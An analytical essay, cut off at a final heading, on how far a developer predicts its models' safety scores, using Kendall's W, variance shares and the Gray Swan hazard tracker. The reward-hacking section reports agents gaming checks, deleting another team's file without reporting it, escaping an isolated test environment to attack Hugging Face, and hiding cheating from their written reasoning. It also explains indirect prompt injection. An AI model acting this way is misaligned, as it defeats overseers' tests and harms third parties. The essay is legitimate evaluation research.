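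Training compute is a much worse measure of capability now. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given capability about sixfold a year, so equal compute doesn't imply equal capability in models released a year apart. Larger models aren't always more capable, either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at the research group Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI found its very large GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes how some models keep improving when they have more computing power to work through a problem. The same weights can therefore be more or less capable depending on the computing power used for each answer, which training figures don't include.

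Developers also keep the training compute of many leading models secret. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. In response, the outside analyst Vladimir Nesov halved a guess at the computing power behind some Claude Opus models and cut the estimate of their active parameters from 650 billion to about 450 billion. He posted the revisions on the forum LessWrong, in a thread begun by backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

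Errors like these are especially damaging because they affect one developer's models together. If safety improves by 2 to 3 points with each doubling of compute, and public estimates for every Claude model are four times too high, a statistical model would predict safety scores for Claude models that are 4 to 6 points too high. Anthropic would then seem to do that much worse for its scale. Random errors would partly cancel within each company, since some models would look too large and others too small, but a consistent error does not cancel and looks exactly like a developer effect.

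Companies publish some other measures of their training, including pretraining loss, which is how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to act as an assistant. OpenAI published its loss curve a month before Kaplan released Anthropic's. But each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*), so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect the later training, which includes much of what developers do about safety.

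Researchers can get reliable model sizes by studying only open-weight models, as Nakao and Takemoto did when they related size to safety in 46 of them. But this excludes every Claude model, and Anthropic is one of the developers whose safety scores most need explaining.

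## Eighteen behaviours compared across six developers

Wang and colleagues tested only blackmail, leaking and resistance to jailbreaks. A company whose models do well on those tests could still do badly on others. Between February and June 2026, Bosnjakovic gave 18 kinds of test to 18 models from six developers to check whether the developers rank in the same order across many behaviours.

Most of these behaviours concern whether a model shows sound judgement more than whether it helps with dangerous tasks. Five are forms of sycophancy (deferring to people or telling them what they want to hear). Others include false balance, overconfidence and treating people merely as a means to an end.

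### How the test works

Each item is a passage of two to four sentences with four blanks, and the model chooses an option for each blank. One blank, the probe, measures the behaviour. The other three are decoys about unrelated details, which should make it harder for the model to recognise what the item tests. An invented item on deference to authority might read:

> The engineers met in a [blank 1] room on a [blank 2] morning. A professor with forty years' experience insisted that a new bridge was sound, but a trainee's calculation showed that it would crack under load. The chair decided to [blank 3] and to send out the minutes by [blank 4].

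Blank 3 is the probe, and its five options run from no deference to complete deference:

| Option for blank 3 | Score |
|---|---|
| rely on the calculation, whoever made it | 1 |
| rely mainly on the calculation, but ask the professor to comment | 2 |
| give the calculation and the professor's opinion equal weight | 3 |
| rely mainly on the professor's opinion, but record the calculation | 4 |
| accept the professor's opinion because of the professor's experience | 5 |

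The model sees the options in shuffled order and without the scores. Its result for a behaviour is its average score over 118 to 258 such items. AI models wrote the items, and other models rated how well each one measured the behaviour so that Bosnjakovic could discard the weak ones.

The decoys may have no effect, since a controlled comparison found no evidence that they changed the scores. Filling in a story is also different from advising a real user. Bosnjakovic acknowledges that the test has been validated less thoroughly than some other psychometric tests of language models.

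The differences between developers were modest. On moral sycophancy, Meta's models averaged 2.03 and Anthropic's 1.48. On deference to authority, Mistral's averaged 1.94 and Anthropic's 1.59. Of 230 possible pairings of developers across the 18 behaviours, 79 showed a statistically significant difference of at least 0.2 standard deviations. As Bosnjakovic says, the tests overstate significance because they treat hundreds of answers from three or four models as independent evidence.

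### Kendall's W

Bosnjakovic separated 14 behaviours with a defined failure from four that concern values and have no correct answer, such as a model's attitude to economic inequality or to existing institutions. For each of the 14, Bosnjakovic ranked the five developers that took part in every run, giving rank 1 to the developer whose models showed the failure least.

| Developer | Sum of 14 ranks | Mean rank |
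|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 23 | 1.64 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 2.29 |
| Mistral | 39 | 2.79 |
| Google | 53 | 3.79 |
| Meta | 63 | 4.50 |

Anthropic came first or second on 13 of the 14 behaviours, and Meta came last on ten. Anthropic came fourth on the remaining behaviour, smoothing over conflict at the expense of the truth, where the five developers' averages differed by only 0.07 points.

Kendall's W measures how well a set of rankings agree, from 0 for no overall agreement to 1 for identical rankings. If the 14 rankings had nothing in common, each developer's ranks would add up to about 42. The actual sums differ from 42 by −19, −10, −3, 11 and 21, and the squares of these differences add up to 1,032. If all 14 rankings had been identical, the sums would have been 14, 28, 42, 56 and 70, and the squared differences would have added up to 1,960. W is the first total divided by the second:

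W = 1,032 ÷ 1,960 = 0.527

Fourteen random rankings would give a W of about 0.07 on average, and the published p-value is 6 × 10⁻⁶. Some of the 14 behaviours overlap, since five are kinds of sycophancy and false balance appears twice, the second time with its scale reversed. This overlap doesn't explain the agreement, because counting false balance once and averaging the sycophancy ranks into a single ranking leaves nine behaviours with a W of 0.50 and a p-value of about 0.001.

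Only three of the value-laden behaviours had results for all five developers. Their W was 0.289 (p = 0.48), slightly below the 0.33 that three random rankings would average. Bosnjakovic concludes that developers differ reliably in how well their models avoid failures, but not in ideological lean. The second half of that conclusion is weak because it rests on only three rankings. If those three had agreed with each other as well as the 14 did, W would have been about 0.66, which still would not have been statistically significant.

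### Random groups of models could also keep their order

The p-value for the 14 behaviours assumes that, without a developer effect, each behaviour would rank the developers in an independent random order. But the same models took all the tests. If some models do worse on nearly every behaviour, any group that includes them will tend to rank low on nearly every behaviour, even if the models were grouped at random.

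Models do seem to differ in this general way. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, many of them conversations in which a simulated user applies increasing pressure. A single underlying score accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in the results, and the average correlation between pairs of behaviours was 0.54.

If Bosnjakovic's 14 behaviours were correlated to the same degree, five random groups of models would have an average W of about 0.5, assuming roughly normal scores. That is close to the published 0.527. The correlations may be weaker in Bosnjakovic's test, but a high W shows only that a developer with a poor average on one behaviour tends to have poor averages on others. It can't establish that models from the same developer resemble each other. A better check would be to reshuffle the 18 models among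 the developers many times and count how often W reached 0.527.

### One small model and Meta's position

Meta's results show how much a single model can affect a developer's average. Its smallest model in the study, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 2.23 on false balance, while its other two scored 1.44 and 1.34. The better of those two beat all three of Anthropic's models. Without the small model, Meta's average would fall from 1.67, the worst of any developer, to 1.39, slightly better than Anthropic's 1.42. Meta would also move from fifth to third on emotional sycophancy, but it would still come last on moral sycophancy, emotional calibration and defensiveness about AI consciousness.

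Bosnjakovic kept Meta's very small model in the comparison because a firm that standardises on open-weight models would probably use one like it for cheap, routine work. Including it makes sense for comparing companies' product ranges, but is less helpful for judging how well Meta trains its models, because Meta's rank then partly reflects its decision to release such a small one.

Anthropic's models were much more alike. They came from three generations and three price tiers, but their scores on false balance ranged only from 1.40 to 1.45.

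### From spread to shares of variance

To compare the gaps between developers with the gaps within them, Bosnjakovic divided the standard deviation of the developers' averages by the average standard deviation among models from the same developer. The ratio ranged from 0.84 for false balance to 2.09 for moral sycophancy.

A ratio of standard deviations converts into a rough share of variance. If the standard deviation is 1 within developers and R between them, the variances are 1 and R², so the developer's raw share is R² ÷ (R² + 1).

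Like η², this share runs too high. Even if developers made no difference, averages of three models would vary by about a third as much as individual models do, and the raw share would be about 0.25. Subtracting a third from R² removes this noise:

| Step | False balance | Moral sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio, R | 0.84 | 2.09 |
| R² | 0.71 | 4.37 |
| Raw share, R² ÷ (R² + 1) | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| R² − ⅓ | 0.37 | 4.03 |
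| Corrected share, (R² − ⅓) ÷ (R² − ⅓ + 1) | 0.27 | 0.80 |

The corrected share estimates the ICC. On most behaviours the ratio was close to 1, which would make the corrected share about 0.40. Wang and colleagues' figures of 0.34 and 0.57 are similar, but only theirs allow for capability.

The conversion assumes three models per developer, though some had four. Five or six developers are also too few to estimate the spread between them precisely. In addition, the conversion treats the average standard deviation within developers as typical of all of them. On false balance, the standard deviation was 0.03 among Anthropic's models and 0.49 among Meta's. These two average 0.26, but a variance calculation needs their root mean square, which is 0.35. Using the smaller number makes the developer's share look too large, so the true share for false balance is probably below 0.27.

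Bosnjakovic states that the developer is not the main source of variance in the models' behaviour. Moral sycophancy looks like an exception when models' averages are compared. The developer accounts for a tiny share of the variance among individual answers, with an earlier version of the paper reporting an ICC of about 0.01 for false balance. Bosnjakovic therefore recommends that buyers treat a developer's record as a starting expectation and test the particular model they intend to use.

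The recommendations have become more cautious as the study has grown. The abstract of Bosnjakovic's first version, which covered nine models, described a persistent "lab signal" and warned of echo chambers in systems that rely on one provider. An early version also advised mixing models from different companies so that they could check each other. The current version withdraws that advice, citing an experiment in which a mixed chain of models still amplified bias.

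### How a ranking can last while every company improves

Newer models did better in 26 of Bosnjakovic's 30 comparisons across major version changes. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 1.73 on deference to authority, while the later Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.54 and 1.51. There was no such trend across point releases, the smaller updates between major versions, or between larger and smaller models of the same generation.

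The published p-value for this result, 3 × 10⁻⁵, was calculated as if the 30 comparisons were independent. But they come from only four version changes, and a model that becomes less sycophantic in one way will probably become less sycophantic in others. If each version change is counted once, the probability of four improvements out of four by chance is 1 in 16.

General improvement doesn't have to disturb the order of the companies. Suppose two developers have these invented scores, with lower scores better:

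| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| B | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Both developers improve by 0.4 points between generations, and A leads B by 0.3 in each. The developers' ranking stays the same, although generation accounts for 64 per cent of the variance among the four scores and developer for only 36. B's newer model also beats A's older one, so a buyer who went by company name alone could choose the worse model. In a study that included only A's newer model and B's older one, A's lead would appear to be 0.7 points, more than twice its real size.

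According to Bosnjakovic, the companies stay in the same order as their models improve. But there are only about three models per developer, so many generations have just one model, which is weak evidence that the order persists.

On at least one kind of behaviour, the order has reversed. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games from economics. They included the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. These are the cooperation rates for successive generations of two companies' cheaper models:

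| Model line | Earliest | Next | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5) | 50.3% | 38.5% | 6.3% |
| Google Flash (Gemini 2.0, 2.5, 3) | 8.3% | 28.5% | 56.8% |

Cooperation in a game isn't a safety score, and a company may have good reasons to build a model that plays to win. OpenAI's decline may also be limited to its smaller models, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time, though only against opponents that followed fixed rules. Affonso still found that a model's provider predicted cooperation better than its size or generation did. But a prediction based on OpenAI's and Google's earlier models would have been wrong about which company's next model would cooperate more.

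### Other signs of a developer signature

Petrova and Burden's scenarios independently test Bosnjakovic's ranking. Anthropic and OpenAI again came first and second, followed by Google and Meta. Mistral, third in Bosnjakovic's study, came last. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.7, and two unrelated rankings of five developers would agree at least that well by chance about one time in nine. A Claude model graded the answers and might have favoured Anthropic, but graders from OpenAI and Google gave Claude models a similar advantage.

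Petrova and Burden's published scores allow a direct estimate of the developer's share. Six developers had at least three models each, 21 in total. The developer accounts for 85 per cent of the variance in the models' overall scores, or 79 per cent after correcting for chance with the ordinary ε². That is far more than Wang and colleagues found, but it doesn't allow for capability, which correlated at 0.72 with the general alignment score across 19 models. Openness could also explain part of it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mostly keep their weights closed, while Petrova and Burden class the models from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral as open. Dividing the 21 models into these two groups accounts for 57 per cent of the variance.

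An older comparison, *Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), ran 26 models from 14 organisations on 57 safety datasets and correlated each model's results with every other model's. Models from the same organisation had more similar patterns of strengths and weaknesses. This doesn't mean they were similarly safe overall, because two models can do worst on the same tests even if one scores higher on all of them.

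Li and colleagues suggest that models from the same company may behave alike because they share training data. They assume that models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learn from similar data and differ mainly in size. But such models probably also share training methods and safety policies. Bilingual models such as GLM, DeepSeek, Yi and Qwen also formed a cluster, although different companies built them. Languages, or training data in those languages, may therefore explain some of the similarity that a comparison of companies would attribute to the developer.

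Developer signatures also appear in tests unrelated to safety. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of capability scores, which looks for the few weighted combinations of tests that capture most of the differences between models. The first combination gave every test a positive weight, captured about half the variance and amounted to general capability. The second gave positive weight to tasks in which a model operates a computer or works as an agent, and negative weight to vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on it were all Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness".

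This second combination was only borderline significant, and the method may have exaggerated it because Epoch AI filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, which for a Claude model would often be other Claude models. The combination may also reflect a skill more than a developer's style. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) separated capability into four skills, one of them agentic work. However, only 6 per cent of the possible scores were available, so the analysis needed extra assumptions to settle on those four.

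Anthropic stands out in several of these comparisons and may account for much of the apparent similarity between models from the same developer. When Affonso compared the wording of the models' explanations for their moves, Anthropic's models were clearly more like each other than like other companies' models. When Affonso excluded Anthropic's models, models from the same company were no more alike than models from different companies.

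## One developer, different hazards: the Gray Swan tracker of December 2026

Companies have already replaced many of the models in those comparisons. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public competitions in which people try to break them, launched a website covering newer models on 1 December 2026. The site, called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, has reports on 78 models and results from 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan publishes the scores but keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

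Gray Swan runs the same tests on different developers' models, so its scores are easier to compare than the companies' own figures. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 against hidden malicious instructions with a Gray Swan benchmark, an attack tool called Shade and 129 of its own browser environments, while OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 with an internal evaluation. But Gray Swan has not run every test on every model in the tracker. It has run its chemical and biological misuse tests on 54 models and its reward-hacking test on only 20.

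### How often agents cheat

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in how a task is checked instead of doing the task. Gray Swan's test also counts an agent as cheating if it reaches a goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that programmers' tools reuse. The agent would have passed a check that measured only free space, but it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

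The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. These are the scores of ten of the 20 models:

| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
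| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Google | Another Gemini 4 model | 19.5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |

The 19.5 is the top of the range Faisal gives for the Gemini 4 models. The other ten models include two from OpenAI, which scored between 0.8 and 4.1 per cent, and four open-weight models, which scored between 16.6 and 44.1 per cent.

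The order of the best models is uncertain. Repeating a scenario shows how consistently a model behaves in it, but is little evidence of how the model would behave in a different one. A model could score 4.1 per cent by always cheating in one of the 25 scenarios and almost never in the rest, so replacing a few scenarios might reorder the leaders. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, or from just above GPT-6.2 Sol's score to just below Gemini 4 Neon's. The gap between these models and Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash is much too large to be explained by the choice of scenarios.

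A company's agents may score low on this test and still cheat elsewhere. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke out of their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI's models may have improved since then, or Gray Swan's more ordinary tasks may not provoke the same behaviour. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat.

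Cheating can also be hard to detect. AISI found that models did not reliably admit it when asked, and often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. However, MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites an analysis in which 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes came with an explicit rationale. If a grader relies partly on written reasoning, a model that writes less of it may look more honest than it is.

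### How one model changes the developer's share

The ten scores in the table average 18.4 per cent, and their squared distances from that average add up to 4,174. Differences between the four developers' averages account for 2,338 of this total, and differences between models from the same developer for the other 1,836:

η² = 2,338 ÷ 4,174 = 0.56

Random labels would give 0.33 on average. The share corrected for chance is

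ε² = (2,338 − 3 × 1,836 ÷ 6) ÷ 4,174 = 0.34

By this calculation, the developer accounts for about a third of the variation. But Google's four models account for 1,769 of the 1,836 points of within-developer variation, mainly because Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 43 percentage points above the next-worst Google model. Without Gemini 3.8 Flash, ε² rises to 0.88.

Grok 4.7 has the opposite effect because it is the only xAI model in the table, so all of its distance from the other companies counts as a difference between developers. The last column repeats the calculation with each score replaced by its rank, as Wang and colleagues did:

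| Models included | η² | ε² | ε² on ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Without Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Without Grok 4.7 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Without either | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.69 |

The developer explains between 18 and 88 per cent of the spread in scores, depending on which one or two models are left out. The range is so wide because the calculation squares the differences between scores, which gives the two extreme models most of the influence. Using ranks instead limits that influence, because Gemini 3.8 Flash is then only one place below Grok 4.7, and the developer's share stays close to 70 per cent. So the developer predicts the order of these models fairly consistently, but it predicts the size of the gaps between them poorly. A buyer would care about the gaps too, since Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more than three times as often as any other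 Google model in the table.

The result on ranks is unlikely to be due to chance. Randomly shuffling the developer labels among these ten models would produce a Kruskal–Wallis statistic at least this high only about 2 per cent of the time.

Adding the two other OpenAI models would raise the ordinary ε² for the full set from 0.34 to between 0.44 and 0.46, whatever their exact scores. The effect of adding the four open-weight models would be harder to interpret. They come from at least three developers, including Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, so at least two of those developers would have only one open-weight model each. Failure-First had the same weakness, with 21 models from 12 providers.

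### Release date, price and open weights

Newer models cheated less than older ones at Anthropic and Google, the only companies with both in the table. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent. Every Gemini 4 model cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Part of Google's poor average therefore comes from including an older model, and the table has no older OpenAI model.

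Leaving out Claude Opus 5 as well as Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash leaves only recent models from three developers, and ε² rises from 0.49 to 0.67. That fits the idea that mixing generations hides some of the difference between companies. But only seven models remain, and choosing which models to drop after seeing the scores can produce almost any answer.

Comparing models that came out together is safer. Gray Swan's reports on GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen are all dated between 12 and 18 November 2026. OpenAI's two models had an average cheating rate of about 1 per cent and Google's two about 13 per cent, so release date can't explain that gap. But the two Gemini models differed by 10.6 points, almost as much as the two companies' averages, so someone who knew only that a model was a Gemini 4 could not estimate its cheating rate well.

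Price may matter as well. Google's Flash models are its cheaper line, and a company might spend less on training cheaper models to behave. But GPT-6.2 Sol is also a cheaper model, and it scored almost the same as the flagship Astra. One clear pair at one company isn't enough to tell whether cheaper models generally cheat more.

These figures also don't adjust for capability. A strong model may look safe here because it can do the task properly and has less need to take a shortcut, whereas on AgentHarm a weak model could look safe because it failed at harmful tasks. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are among the most capable available, so some of their advantage over other developers could come from ability. An adjustment like Wang and colleagues' would help to test this, preferably using a measure of agentic skill instead of exam knowledge.

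The effect of open weights is hard to separate from the effect of the developer when a company's tested models are all open or all closed. The open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst on the test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. The models that cheated least were all closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But openness can't be the whole explanation, because the two models that cheated most, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, are also closed.

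### Google leads on a different hazard

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email, a document or a piece of code, and the agent may follow them as if the user had given them. Gray Swan measures the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds.

Google's newest models did best on this test. The chance was 2.3 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and slightly higher for Anthropic's Claude models. It was 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. InternetUA reports that open-weight models as a group did much worse than closed ones.

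Google's lead is recent. When Gray Swan tested an earlier generation of models, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of cases, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded in 63 per cent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports rates as high as 92 per cent for rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. The benchmark has since changed, so the old and new percentages aren't comparable, but Google has moved from behind Anthropic to slightly ahead. A buyer who relied on the earlier ranking would have underestimated the Gemini 4 models.

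OpenAI led Google on the two misuse tests, which measure how often a single attempt to get help with a chemical or biological weapon gets past a model's safeguards. The same three models took both of these tests and the reward-hacking test:

| Model | Chemical misuse (%) | Biological misuse (%) | Reward hacking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
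| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7 | 6.2 | 8.0 |

Both OpenAI models beat Gemini 4 Neon on all three tests, but the gap varied widely between tests. Neon's rate was about twice Astra's on biological misuse, four times on chemical misuse and ten times on reward hacking.

### What an overall ranking hides

Statisticians call this kind of dependence an interaction. The developer-by-hazard interaction is the part of a developer's score on one hazard that neither the developer's overall record nor the general difficulty of the hazard can predict:

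interaction = score − developer's average − hazard's average + overall average

Suppose two invented developers have these rates of unsafe behaviour:

| Developer | Cheating (%) | Prompt injection (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 12 | 7 |
| Q | 14 | 4 | 9 |
| Average | 8 | 8 | 8 |

P's interaction on cheating is 2 − 7 − 8 + 8 = −5, so P cheats 5 points less than expected from its overall average. The other three interactions are also 5 points in size, and the four squares add up to 100. The developers' averages each differ from 8 by 1 point, which contributes 4 to the total of 104. The developer's overall effect therefore accounts for 4 per cent of the variation, although the developers differ by 12 points on cheating and 8 on prompt injection.

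A single ranking would put P first. But a buyer who wants an agent to read email from strangers might give prompt injection twice the weight of cheating. Q would then come first, with a weighted average of 7.3 to P's 8.7, so each company could truthfully advertise itself as the safer one.

The tracker contains a milder reversal. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated about half as often as the best Gemini 4 model, but the best Gemini 4 models resisted prompt injection slightly better than Claude. An average of the two tests would also depend on Gray Swan's arbitrary choice to count 15 attacks for prompt injection. Counting more attacks would raise the prompt injection rates and give them more weight in the average.

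The tracker suggests that some models are weak against several kinds of attack, while which model ranks first depends more on the attack tested. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable model to prompt injection. It was also the easiest of 24 models to break in Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, where 11.4 per cent of attempts against it succeeded. The hardest to break was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3 per cent.

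Bosnjakovic's rankings allow a rough estimate of how large the interaction can be. Each developer has one rank on each of 14 behaviours, so Kendall's W is the share of the variation in ranks associated with developers' overall positions. It was 0.53. The other 47 per cent combined interaction and chance, even though many of the behaviours were closely related. The interaction could easily be larger for hazards as different as cheating and help with weapons.

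The type of hazard can also matter a great deal without any interaction between developer and hazard. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* tested ten kinds of risk, with 25 prompts for each. The models averaged 95.7 per cent safe on misinformation but only 24.3 per cent on privacy and impersonation. That 71-point gap is about twice the gap between the best and worst models' overall averages. If every model had dropped by the same 71 points, the ranking of companies would have been the same on both kinds of risk. To detect an interaction, researchers need to know whether some companies' models dropped more than others'.

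No provider in that evaluation was fully safe across all ten domains, but one could still have been the safest in every domain. Twenty-five prompts are too few to show which company is safest in a particular domain. Chance would often move a middling score by ten points, so the ranking would shift from one domain to the next even if the companies' true order stayed the same.

### Gray Swan's commercial ties

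Gray Swan works with several of the companies it ranks. It sells private evaluations to AI developers and is preparing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes an earlier Gray Swan competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 prompt-injection attacks on 13 models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes helped design the competition. The paper about it (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from all three companies.

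Under its published independence policy, Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control over the results. Faisal adds that a written policy on conflicts of interest covers this work. Gray Swan also discloses some connections in its changelog. The entry for 2 December 2026 includes a credit to Meta on the reward-hacking benchmark, as well as prompt-injection results for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". That label suggests that the company sometimes tests its own technology alongside other companies' models.

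The scores show no obvious bias towards partners, since Nvidia's model had the worst published result on prompt injection, but a subtler bias is possible. A developer that buys private tests from Gray Swan or helps design its competitions may learn which kinds of attack Gray Swan favours and train its models to resist them. Its models would then do better on the tracker than against attackers who use other methods, and the advantage would look like a developer effect. Keeping the test items secret stops models from memorising them but doesn't rule out this kind of training.

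Gray Swan publishes the full results by model and environment under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, so outsiders can check the developer's share on all 20 models and test whether it holds when they leave out one environment at a time. To find out whether familiarity with Gray Swan's methods helps, they would need to give the same models a comparable test written by someone else.

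## When the conditions of use and the scoring matter more than the model

Gray Swan tests every model in the same way. In practice, one hospital might let a model answer from memory while another gives it reference material to read first. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares the effect of such choices with the effect of the model. The study gave 34 open-weight models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions.

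A radiologist had already marked the options that could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement if a doctor acted on them. A model makes a high-risk error when it gives a wrong answer that carries this mark. Wind and colleagues call a risky wrong answer dangerously overconfident if the model keeps choosing it when they repeat the question, usually 20 times. These are the averages for the 34 models:

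| Condition | What the model received with the question | Accuracy (%) | High-risk error (%) | Dangerous overconfidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Nothing | 73.5 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Clean evidence | A short explanation by a radiologist who knew the answer | 94.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Conflict evidence | The same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Standard retrieval | Material retrieved from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference | 76.0 | 9.6 | 5.7 |
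| Agentic retrieval | A report that an AI system compiled from Radiopaedia in several steps | 78.1 | 10.3 | 8.0 |
| Maximum context | As much retrieved material as the model could take in | 74.0 | 10.6 | 6.0 |

With 34 models and six conditions, there are 204 results for each measure. Wind and colleagues divided the variation among them as follows:

| Source of variation | Accuracy (%) | High-risk error (%) | Dangerous overconfidence (%) |
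|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | 43 | 45 | 38 |
| Model family | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| Interaction of family and condition | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Everything else | 42 | 43 | 37 |

"Everything else" is variation between models of the same family. It is large partly because the families include models of very different sizes. Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, range from 0.5 billion to 235 billion parameters.

### Why the family's share is so small

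The seven families come from six developers, because Google built both Gemma and MedGemma. Merging those two families could only lower the raw share, so the developer accounts for at most 9, 8 and 17 per cent of the variation in the three measures.

Some of the variation attributed to family may be due to chance. Sorting 34 models into seven random groups can be expected to explain 6 ÷ 33, or 18 per cent, of the variation in their overall averages. For accuracy, family explains at least 9 ÷ (9 + 42) of that variation, also 18 per cent. The share would be higher if much of the 42 came from related models responding differently to the conditions.

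The choice of conditions also reduces the family's share. Two of the six conditions, clean evidence and conflict evidence, produce nearly all of the variation between conditions. The squared distances of the six average high-risk error rates from their mean add up to 80, while the sum for the other four conditions alone is 3. With clean evidence, a model is given an explanation of the right answer, so it needs little knowledge of radiology to answer correctly. Wind and colleagues treat this condition as an upper limit that no hospital could achieve in practice. In a study limited to the other four conditions, condition would probably account for less than 5 per cent of the variation in high-risk errors, and the family's share would almost certainly be larger.

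Clean evidence also made the models' error rates more alike. Within families, the standard deviation of the high-risk error rate fell from 3.8 percentage points in the closed-book condition to 1.0 with clean evidence. Every family's average with clean evidence was between 1.5 and 3.7 per cent. A hospital that could supply evidence that good would have much less reason to care who built the model, at least for questions like these.

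The developer's share can be much larger when the conditions don't vary. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, gave 11 models the same 901 socially sensitive prompts. The same three judge models rated every answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims, and the researchers combined the ratings into a risk score. Four developers had two models each:

| Developer | Average risk scores of its two models |
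|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.16, 0.45 |
| Google | 0.46, 0.56 |
| OpenAI | 0.75, 1.21 |
| Meta | 1.97, 2.15 |

The ordinary ε² for these eight models is 0.92, or 0.60 without Meta. Eight models are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result can differ from the clinical study's without contradicting it, because a developer's share applies only to the conditions under which it was measured. Variation between conditions doesn't matter to a buyer who will run every candidate model in the same way. A hospital that hasn't yet decided how to use its model may gain more from improving the evidence than from changing supplier.

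The choice of model can be the largest factor in a safety score even when the developer explains none of the difference. *When No Benchmark Exists* describes a test in which one AI model, the auditor, plays the user and another judges the conversation. The tested model had a partial η² of 0.52, compared with 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. (Partial η² compares each factor only with the unexplained variation, so the figures can add up to more than 1.) All the tested models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, in three sizes, with their refusals either intact or removed, so the company that originally trained them explained none of the difference. In the clinical study, the partial η² for accuracy was 0.51 for condition and 0.18 for family.

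### The same answers under different scorers

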